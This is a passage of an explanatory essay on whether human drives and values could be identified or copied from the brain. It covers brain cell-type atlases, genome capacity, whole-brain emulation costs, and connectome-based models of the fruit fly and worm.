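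Yao and colleagues suggest an evolutionary explanation that partly agrees with the preprint. They think the deep brain has many dedicated cell types because it handles feeding, reproduction and other matters of survival. But they expect these types to be old and little changed, while types in the cortex diversified faster. The preprint holds that learning regions have kept similar numbers of types over evolutionary time, and that even the midbrain has gained new ones recently. The preprint's exponents can't settle this disagreement because they compare brain regions within one species.

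The pattern is probably real. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true types. They had the most difficulty with the midbrain and hindbrain, where large neurons often broke during preparation, and they sorted the surviving cells more finely to compensate. But Langlieb and colleagues sequenced nuclei instead of whole cells and also found the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus.

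It is much less clear how many of these types are related to goals. The brainstem also controls breathing, balance and the facial muscles, and a neuron that helps time a swallow is not evidence of what a person wants. The preprint places reflexes and drives in the same subsystem, so even if its explanation is correct, we can't count drives by counting types.

### What fits in a genome

A rough calculation separately supports the distinction between innate drives and learned content. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so holds two bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This is an upper limit on the genetic information about the brain, since the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

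The brain's 86 billion neurons have something like 170 trillion connections. Suppose we wanted to list every connection, grouped by the neuron that sends the signal. Each entry would have to identify the receiving neuron, and picking out one of 86 billion takes 37 bits. The whole list would need

170 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 6.3 quadrillion bits ≈ 790 terabytes

or about a million times the capacity of the genome, even before recording how strong each connection is.

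The genome therefore can't contain an arbitrary wiring diagram, but it could contain rules for generating a wiring diagram. One rule might be that neurons of type A connect to nearby neurons of type B. The 3,313 human subclusters give about 11 million ordered pairs of types, so a table of which types connect to which would take about 1.4 megabytes, less than 0.2% of the genome's capacity.

Cell types matter for drives partly because the genome cannot single out individual neurons. It can, however, give a group of neurons a distinctive set of active genes, which guide the group's connections. Linking a sensor for salty blood to the urge to drink is easier if the relevant neurons differ chemically from their neighbours. A brain region that gets its content from experience depends less on such differences.

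The calculation is compatible with some knowledge of the world being innate. According to the magazine Asterisk, the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, detects movement, threats and faces using largely innate rules. A crude template for a face takes very little information. But the genome can't contain anything that depends on events in a person's life, such as the coffee drinker's opinion of the two cafés or a nurse's loyalty to a particular friend. It can at most supply the drives and learning rules from which these attachments developed.

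The human genome is hard to interpret despite its small size. Geneticists have had nearly the whole sequence since 2003, but they can't identify a drive by reading it. Genes affect behaviour only through the long process of brain development in the embryo, so researchers mostly study drives in the finished circuits.

### Experiments that tie a drive to its cells

The atlases make these experiments easier. Langlieb and colleagues found small combinations of genes, typically three per type, that uniquely identify 93% of the mouse cell types. Researchers can use such combinations to activate one type of neuron without activating its neighbours. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites rodent studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea, a hunger for air or the effects of social isolation. Oka, Ye and Zuker reported in 2015 that one population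 of neurons drives thirst and a separate one suppresses it.

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus through which isolation creates an unpleasant state, according to Asterisk. This state motivates a mouse to look for company and makes it interact more when it finds some. Dulac's team calls this social homeostasis because the need for company grows with deprivation, as hunger does. A reward function for a mouse would therefore have to include how long the mouse has been alone, since the same companion is more rewarding after a week of isolation than after an hour.

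A single drive can involve several groups of cells. In 2016, Matthews and colleagues linked the experience of isolation to dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, which is in the brainstem, not the hypothalamus. Researchers looking for the source of loneliness would have to work out how the dorsal raphe neurons interact with those in the hypothalamus, and whether one group produces the need while the other signals it.

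Drives also change as an animal grows up. Harvard MCB's *The Development of Instincts at the Single Cell Level* describes a study in which Dulac's laboratory tracked more than 150 types of neuron in the preoptic area of the mouse hypothalamus at nine ages. Most of these types were already present two weeks after conception, but they matured at different times. Neurons for thirst matured around birth, when mice start to drink milk, and many neurons for social behaviour did not mature until puberty. Harris Kaplan, who led the study, cautions that the timing doesn't show whether changes in the cells cause the changes in behaviour or the reverse.

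The laboratory also tested whether these neurons need experience to develop. It raised some mice in total darkness and studied five kinds of mutant. Only the mutants that could not detect pheromones differed significantly, and as adults these mice parent, fight and mate abnormally. So an innate drive may still need the right input to develop normally. An AI with a copy of the adult circuit might not behave as expected if it developed without the signals the circuit evolved to receive.

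The causal evidence in people comes mostly from patients. The preprint lists a few who felt despair, shame or déjà vu after doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus with electrodes. It also mentions extreme generosity, but the source it cites is a case series about Parkinson's disease and dopamine, so medication may have been the cause. The stimulation cases suggest that stimulating the deep brain can produce a complex emotion without the events that would normally cause it. They don't show that the hypothalamus contains any concept of shame, since the stimulation probably affects the cortex too. An electrode also activates many kinds of cell, along with any fibres passing through, so these cases can't link an emotion to a cell type.

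### What a catalogue leaves out

Sequencing shows which genes a cell was using when researchers collected it, but not what makes the cell fire, which other cells it affects or what the animal does as a result. For example, the preprint notes that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor for GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. It also notes that in studies of addiction, the receptor affects the aversion to a drug, the pleasure of taking it and the urge to relapse. Knowing that a type of neuron has the receptor is therefore not enough to tell what that neuron does.

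Mouse results may not carry over to people either, since a drive traced in a mouse may use different cells in a person. Tadross and colleagues tried to match the 413 neuron types in their human atlas with 320 from the mouse hypothalamus, and found no counterpart for 131 (32%) of the human types. This was partly because the two atlases cover slightly different tissue, but in the areas that both sampled well, 30 of 91 human types still had no match. Some of these may be mouse types that the software split differently.

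The comparison between mice and humans is furthest along for appetite. Damage to the genes of one hypothalamic pathway causes severe obesity in both species, which is about as close as human genetics gets to a perturbation experiment. In mice, one group of neurons in this pathway contains separate populations that respond to leptin, a hormone from body fat, and to GLP-1. Tadross and colleagues found receptors for both in the corresponding human cell type. Drugs such as semaglutide act on the GLP-1 receptor and appear to work partly through these neurons, so a difference like this between species could mislead researchers about how a human drive works even when they have the right pathway.

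Monkeys are more closely related to humans than mice are, and researchers can perturb their neurons in ways they can't in people. But *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* compares humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, but the basal ganglia do not include the hypothalamus. For most human drives, researchers still have neither a confirmed match in another primate nor a direct test in people.

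## How close is science to copying a whole brain?

A working copy of a brain would contain the brain's drives even if nobody had identified the cells that produce them. When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap for whole-brain emulation in 2008, the only animal with a complete connectome was a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have since mapped the nervous system of the fruit fly and made much larger recordings of living brains. But nobody has emulated any animal's brain, including the worm's.

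The work has three parts. Researchers have to record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and build a running model from the results. Zanichelli and colleagues, who reviewed progress since the roadmap, set out what a "minimal brain emulation" would need:

- a complete wiring diagram with verified synapses
- neurons from the whole body, or close to it
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells other than neurons
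- neurons modelled as several connected compartments, because signals can change on their way through a cell's branches
- synapses that change with experience, including the growth and loss of connections
- several interacting systems of neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how neurons respond to other signals
- time steps of microseconds

They also scored existing models on ten similar features. No model did well on all ten, and some features did not appear in any model.

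### Recording a living brain

Electrodes can time a neuron's spikes to within a millisecond, but they pick up only nearby cells, typically hundreds to a few thousand in one experiment. Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium rushes into a firing cell, then film the brain through a microscope. But they often take only a few pictures a second, and a neuron can fire several times between pictures.

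Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues use for a whole brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 150 | 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80,000 | 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 1.4% |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | 0.0000001% |

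Brain activity is easiest to record in zebrafish larvae because they are tiny and transparent, but the recordings last only minutes or hours and capture about one image a second, usually with the fish's head held still. A newer method images voltage directly and has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, but the published data come from a single fish.

Mammal brains are harder to image because their tissue scatters light. The best microscopes can image 1 to 1.3 millimetres deep in a mouse's brain. That reaches much of the cortex but not the hypothalamus or brainstem, where many innate drives originate. Calcium imaging isn't an option in people because it requires genetically modifying neurons. The human figure in the table comes from recordings of patients' neurons during brain surgery, each lasting 10 to 20 minutes.

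Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned in smaller animals.

### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain, researchers preserve it chemically after death, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope photographs each slice. Software then aligns the pictures and follows each neuron from one slice to the next. People correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide, so each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) has to be about 10 to 20 nanometres across.

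Small tracing errors add up quickly. With one picture every 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 pictures. If the software makes one mistake per 50,000 pictures on average, it will trace only about 37% of such axons correctly. Many axons are far longer. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious "Blue Place" and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes a mouse neuron with a 70-centimetre axon, which would pass through 35 million pictures.

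The largest complete map so far is of a male fruit fly. The data were public in 2025, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the published map in September 2026. It covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* puts the count lower, at about 150,000 neurons, and reports more than 300 million synapses and about four years of work. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, one AI model filled in the small gaps where blocks of tissue met, and another traced each neuron by filling the space inside its membrane. When researchers compared the map with a female fly's, they found that neurons specific to one sex are mostly in areas for higher-level processing and decision-making.

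Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Software has traced the neurons in one of these datasets, but proofreading was still under way in September 2025. Another fish is especially useful because researchers filmed more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours before preserving its brain, so they can eventually compare that activity with the same fish's wiring. In September 2026, Google Research said its work on fish and mice was ongoing.

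No one has mapped the complete connectome of a mammal. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is about 0.2% of the brain and contains roughly 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of its axons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2% of the brain.

The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, taken from the temporal cortex of a patient during epilepsy surgery. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, and the first release included 104 that people had fully proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. A typical human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the correct share is about 0.00008%.

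### Why the projected cost of a mouse map fell

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that producing a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and proofreading another $7–21 billion. The Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, by the project lead of the 2025 review, now projects about five years and $100 million. It attributes the change to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and better automated tracing.

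Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water. The microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, but if the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, that distance corresponds to about 16 nanometres of the original brain. One team used this method to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex with a standard microscope. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the same sample, showing which synapses excite a neuron, which inhibit it, and where neurons connect electrically. Electron microscopy misses much of this information.

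Protein barcodes help researchers pick up a neuron again after they lose track of it. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. When an axon disappears into a damaged slice, software can look for the same combination on the other side. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automated tracing eight times as accurate as single-colour labelling. But the viruses have to reach almost every neuron, and one of the better viruses that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

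The third advance is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a second model to identify which of the resulting shapes are plausible. On high-quality electron microscope images, it increased proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

A rough calculation suggests that this speed accounts for most of the projected saving. If the rate refers to an hour of a person's time, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. That comes to $74 million at $10 an hour, the rate that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders. At the old speed it would cost about $6.2 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. (Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same Wellcome study for a lower proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion".)

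The $100 million figure is still an optimistic projection. It comes to about $1.40 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects have cost roughly $100 per neuron. The average mouse neuron may be cheaper to trace than the large cells of the cortex, since about 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small. But PATHFINDER's result comes from electron microscope images, whereas the other two advances use light microscopes, and nobody has yet shown all three working together across a large piece of brain.

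### Running a model

A modeller with a wiring diagram still has to decide how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes. The simplest common choice treats a neuron as a single point with a voltage V that follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

where I is the incoming current, R is the cell's resistance, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly it returns to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. This takes as few as 4 to 40 calculations per millisecond. More realistic models track the channels that let charged particles through the membrane, often in several parts of the cell, and need hundreds or thousands of calculations per millisecond. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much of this detail an emulation needs.

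Science is still far from copying even a worm's brain, though the wiring is known. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in a virtual body, which zigzags towards attractive chemicals much as a real worm does. But its makers adjusted the synapses until the model's activity matched recordings, so it isn't a copy of any particular worm. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. The team estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

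Models based on the fly connectome reproduce parts of feeding and grooming behaviour. Allen Institute researchers have modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, most of them simple point neurons.

Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips also used for AI. They had no human connectome, so they inferred the wiring from brain scans. Each three-millimetre cube in the scans contains about two million neurons, so the researchers had to guess how individual cells connect. Asimov Press reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, taking about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time. The project shows that computers can simulate this many neurons, but it did not copy any particular person's brain.

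### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. The table scales up the main tasks using rates researchers have demonstrated on smaller samples. The figures for electron microscopy and storage assume voxels 10 nanometres across. A microscope-year is one microscope running continuously for a year.

| Task | Mouse | Human | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
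| Electron microscopy | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years | 200 million voxels a second |
| Expansion microscopy, current speed | 370 microscope-years | 890,000 microscope-years | 0.001 mm³ every 6.5 hours |
| Expansion microscopy, faster microscope | 7 microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years | 946 million voxels a second instead of 17 million |
| Storing the images | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes | 2 bytes per voxel |
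| Storing them compressed | 8 petabytes | 19 exabytes | 128-fold compression |
| Proofreading | 7.4 million hours | 18 billion hours | PATHFINDER's rate |
| Memory to run the model | 1–2 terabytes | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 15–30 kilobytes per neuron |

Scanning one human brain in ten years would take about 19,000 of the fastest electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000, which would follow from a somewhat slower scanning rate. They put the price of an advanced electron microscope at $0.5–10 million, and maintenance over three to five years at about the same. If each microscope lasts four years, the scan would cost between about $50 billion and $950 billion.

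Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. Microscopes that scan 946 million voxels a second already exist and cost $175,000–250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8–4 billion and could finish the scan in a year. This estimate excludes staff, chemicals and repeated rounds of staining. It also assumes that engineers can maintain that speed at much finer resolution, since these microscopes have so far imaged whole mouse brains too coarsely to trace every neuron.

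Tracing would have to be almost entirely automatic. Eighteen billion hours of proofreading would take about nine million people a year of full-time work, and would cost $180 billion even at $10 an hour. Barcodes would reduce the work, but living neurons have to make the proteins, so the person would need to receive the viruses before death. Twenty-five proteins would give 33 million combinations for 86 billion neurons, so thousands of neurons would share each one. A shared barcode is most confusing when the two neurons are also connected, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would affect only about 10 million neurons, or roughly one in 8,000.

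Storage is a smaller obstacle. The uncompressed images would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, estimated at 16 zettabytes. Compressed 128-fold, they would fit in a few large data centres, and researchers have shown that images can be compressed this much without harming the tracing.

Memory would be a bigger obstacle to running the model than calculation speed. If human neurons need as much memory as mouse neurons, storing the model would take 4,500 to 9,000 of the 288-gigabyte chips available in 2025. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up with the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a detailed model running at normal speed to need an exascale computer, which performs at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

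The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. Human emulation may therefore come well after advanced AI. Asimov Press also expects the first human emulation within decades, but the two forecasts are not independent because the people behind them worked together on the 2025 review. By that review's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could change the schedule considerably.

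### Brains that change as they run

A connectome records a brain's wiring at one moment, but a living brain keeps changing. Synapses strengthen or weaken after use, sometimes for a few seconds and sometimes for hours or days. Neuroscientists think the longer-lasting changes are the basis of learning and memory. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. These changes are collectively called plasticity, and an emulation needs the rules for all of them.

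The best-known rule depends on timing. If one neuron fires shortly before another, the synapse between them gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. A simple version for the first case is

Δw = A exp(−Δt/τ)

where Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the time between the spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by about 0.6% and a gap of 40 milliseconds by about 0.1%. But this rule doesn't correctly predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More complicated versions fit those experiments better.

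The rules that govern how synapses change are hard to find because nobody can watch those changes across a whole brain. The microscopes that show every synapse require dead tissue, so they give only one picture per animal. Comparing animals doesn't solve this, because even genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections. Researchers can follow a few synapses in living tissue, but the changes take hours or days and depend on long chains of chemical reactions inside the cell.

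Neuromodulators make the problem harder. Besides dopamine, they include many neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can spread beyond a single synapse and act for seconds or hours. The worm has 300 neurons and more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included any neuropeptides. Existing sensors can detect only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators, including neuropeptides, in a living brain.

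A mouse study reported by SciTechDaily found that the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, contains separate groups of cells that send the neuromodulator norepinephrine to different targets. One group sends signals mainly to the cortex and forebrain and is involved in learning, while the other affects whether the animal engages with its surroundings at all. Neuroscientists had long thought that the locus coeruleus sent the same signal throughout the brain. A model with a single brain-wide level of norepinephrine would fail to separate these two functions.

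A modeller could avoid simulating plasticity by freezing every synapse at the strength it had when the brain was preserved. Suppose engineers made a frozen copy of the nurse who found out about her friend's mistake, and asked her to spend a month deciding what to do. She would remember the friendship and could follow a question, because ongoing neural activity can hold a thought for a short time. But she would form no lasting memories, so by the afternoon she would have forgotten what she concluded in the morning. She also couldn't pick up new habits or skills, which even people with severe amnesia can do.

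The engineers could give her written notes of her earlier conclusions. Language models work through long problems similarly, by rereading their own text while their internal connections stay fixed. Notes might be enough for a chain of reasoning that she could check line by line. They would help much less if reflection had to change what she cared about, since she could read that she had forgiven her friend yesterday and still feel resentful today.

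Adding plasticity with slightly wrong rules could be worse than leaving it out, because the errors would build up. If a faulty rule made some synapses 1% stronger every day and nothing corrected it, they would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have ways to keep synapses within limits, but an emulation would have to get those right too. The copy might start out much like the nurse and end the year with different values, and it would be hard to tell whether reflection or a modelling error had changed them.

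## Can wiring and recordings reveal what a brain computes?

Researchers with a working copy of someone's brain would still have to work out what its circuits compute to find the person's goals in it. The fruit fly is the best test so far of whether they can. Its wiring diagram has let them predict some simple behaviour very well, but mostly in circuits whose purpose they already knew.

### Predicting what makes a fly eat

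Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled about 127,400 neurons of the fly's central brain as identical point neurons. They took the number of synapses between neurons from the wiring diagram and used predictions from existing software for which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the next neuron's voltage.

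Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fire in every simulation. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring, not just on the network's size and its mix of strong and weak connections.

The team then tested the model in living flies by activating 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off. The model had predicted that activating 11 of the types would make flies extend the proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore right about 101 types, but predicting no extension for every type would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues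 could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

Earlier work suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to mild salt. In the model, however, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. This is better evidence for the model than a match to known results, which researchers could have tuned the model to fit.

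The model is limited because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibitory neurons often have no activity to suppress. It leaves out neuropeptides, and its predictions were wrong for a type of neuron that seems to depend on them. It also omits hunger and thirst, which change how strongly a real fly's taste neurons respond. The model covers how a taste leads to a movement but not what makes a fly want food at one moment and ignore it at another, which matters most for learning an animal's goals.

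### When researchers already know the task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects movement. They took the model's 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from the fly's wiring, which left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips. The training used no recordings of neurons, so they could check the result against 26 published studies.

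Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The trained networks' typical prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types where it was known. The networks also identified the fly's best-known motion detectors. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the brightness preferences but not the preferred directions of motion. Networks trained on the task with only a rough diagram of which cell types connect also made poor predictions.

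This method needs both a detailed wiring diagram and a correct description of the task. Lappalainen and colleagues could describe the task because decades of research had shown that these cells detect motion. In Marr's terms, they knew the computation and used the wiring to find the algorithm. Value learning has no such description. Researchers could assume that a region maximises some utility function and train a model of its wiring to do so, but they would have built that assumption into the model, so the model's success at the task would not confirm the assumption.

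Even with the right wiring and the right task, training produced more than one solution. The team trained 50 networks and examined a cell type that detects upward motion in real flies. The cell detected upward motion in some networks, detected downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of 0.4%. In the downward networks, two types of input neuron had swapped their preferences for light and dark, and later stages could decode the reversed signal correctly. This resembles the chess player whose planner and reward function both change sign, but here a single recording of the cell in a living fly shows which networks have the direction backwards and can be discarded.

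### Different circuits, same rhythm

The classic demonstration of this problem comes from a small circuit of neurons that drives a steady rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, varying the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the synapses. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals, and some of these had very different settings from one another.

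Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. It's easy to see in a chain of three neurons, A, B and C. Suppose A connects to B through 10 synapses and B connects to C through 5. If each synapse of the first kind has strength a and each of the second kind has strength b, then

B = 10a × A and C = 5b × B = 50ab × A

The wiring diagram gives the 10 and the 5, but not the strengths a and b. If A is 1 and C is 100, then ab must be 2, and many pairs of strengths satisfy that.

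| Strengths | Activity of B | Activity of C | C if researchers add 10 to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 20 | 100 | 150 |

Someone who sees only the chain's input and output can't tell these two cases apart, but recording B would do it.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* studies this question in large networks by pairing a "teacher" network, which stands for a real brain, with a "student" that has the same wiring but unknown cell and synapse properties. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's activity shows how much of that activity the wiring determines. The connectome often wasn't enough to determine the network's activity, even when researchers knew the task, but adding recordings from a small subset of neurons was enough. The paper's theory can also show which neurons would be most useful to record.

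*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) reports that the number of neurons researchers need to record depends on how many independent patterns make up the network's activity, not on the network's size. This helps with studying people, since nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain. But the theory assumes a complete and accurate wiring diagram, which doesn't exist for any mammal. A person making choices over a lifetime also probably uses many more patterns of activity than an animal doing one task in a laboratory. Without the wiring diagram, a model can match the activity of every recorded neuron and still have the wrong mechanism if unrecorded neurons were important to the computation.

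Degeneracy matters more because the candidate circuits don't behave alike in every situation. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with different settings can behave identically on their own but respond very differently to the same disturbance. A model of the nurse's brain might match all the recordings from her ordinary working week, yet behave differently from her when she is grieving, on medication or facing a new kind of choice.

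### A computer chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether having the wiring, every cell's properties and a recording of everything would be enough to understand what a brain computes. As a stand-in for a brain, they used the chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and built a simulation that could play Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the chip's behaviour and applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip.

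A wiring analysis like those used on connectomes sorted the transistors into several "types", although the chip physically has only one type. The pair also removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few hundred more were each needed for only one or two of the games. Those transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needs and another doesn't, but a careless researcher might conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. The methods found real structure in the data, but none of them revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

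The wiring was still essential to the simulation, so the study is more discouraging for proposals that rely on understanding a brain than for those that only require copying one.

The chip may be an unfair stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. Silencing neurons in the fly model worked well partly because the researchers knew that the circuit's input signaled sugar and its output moved the proboscis. The chip uses the same parts for everything, and what they represent depends on the program.

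Human brains probably contain both kinds of circuit. A drive such as thirst may have dedicated cells with recognisable inputs and outputs, as it does in mice. The cortex is more like the chip. In a newsletter post, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes that wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and largely determines what a fly's circuits do, whereas much of what mammalian cortex does comes from learning. The fly results are therefore better evidence that researchers could decode human drives than that they could decode what a particular person has come to care about.

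### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Judging a model by how lifelike its behaviour is can badly mislead researchers, who may be tempted to do so when they can't check its inner workings. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulation of the *C. elegans* worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly's body and getting it to walk.

The team based the strengths of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons on the number of synapses in its connectome, and never trained them. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured its posture and the angles of its legs. The team fed a random mixture of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a given neuron normally responds to touch or to chemicals. A separate artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs.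 The team trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, and rewarded it for matching the leg movements of real flies.

The model walked very realistically, with the joint angles and leg coordination of a fly. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly's legs alone use more motor neurons than a worm has. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model reveals nothing about the biology of either animal. All the learning took place in the added network, which needed only sufficiently varied activity as input. They think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's.

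*The digital sphinx* does not test that last claim, and its published peer reviews include a request to do so by substituting random or shuffled wiring. One reviewer also doubts that the model is entirely meaningless. Worm wriggling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a real rhythm that the added network adapted to legs. Steering by sight might have been much harder to fake. The same reviewer asks how the team would have known that their model was useless if its parts had been less obviously mismatched.

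Control experiments help answer this question. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled their model's connection strengths, it stopped working. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) sets up a stricter test for the fly vision model, rewiring the network while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. Another approach compares how well different networks learn. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller built on the fly's own wiring and trained by reinforcement learning. It learned faster and moved more accurately than its comparison networks. This suggests that the fly's wiring suits a fly's body, but it doesn't show that the trained controller moves the legs the way a fly's brain does.

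The sphinx's lesson matters even more for people. A company could simulate a dead man's brain with guessed synapse strengths and train a language model to turn the activity into speech, rewarding it for sounding like his letters. The result might talk movingly about what he valued. But if the language model did all the learning, training it on a simulated worm brain would have produced much the same speech.

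### Eon's fly and the flies that played video games

In March 2026, two weeks before the sphinx paper appeared, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company presented this as a complete brain emulation driving a body and planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years.

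Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team combined the feeding and grooming model, the motion-vision model and an existing simulated body. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but the brain model affects movement through only a handful. A few of these steer, one sets forward speed and others trigger grooming or feeding. The team set the strength of each neuron's effect by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then work out how to move the legs. The visual system runs but hardly affects what the fly does, and Eon calls it "decorative".

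The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, which doesn't quite match the company's description. In both accounts, the walking pattern came from outside the brain model, so realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is right. The brain model determines when the fly turns, stops, grooms and eats, and the 2024 study already contained most of the evidence for those responses. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the motion-vision model, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The obvious test is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the fly still finds its food.

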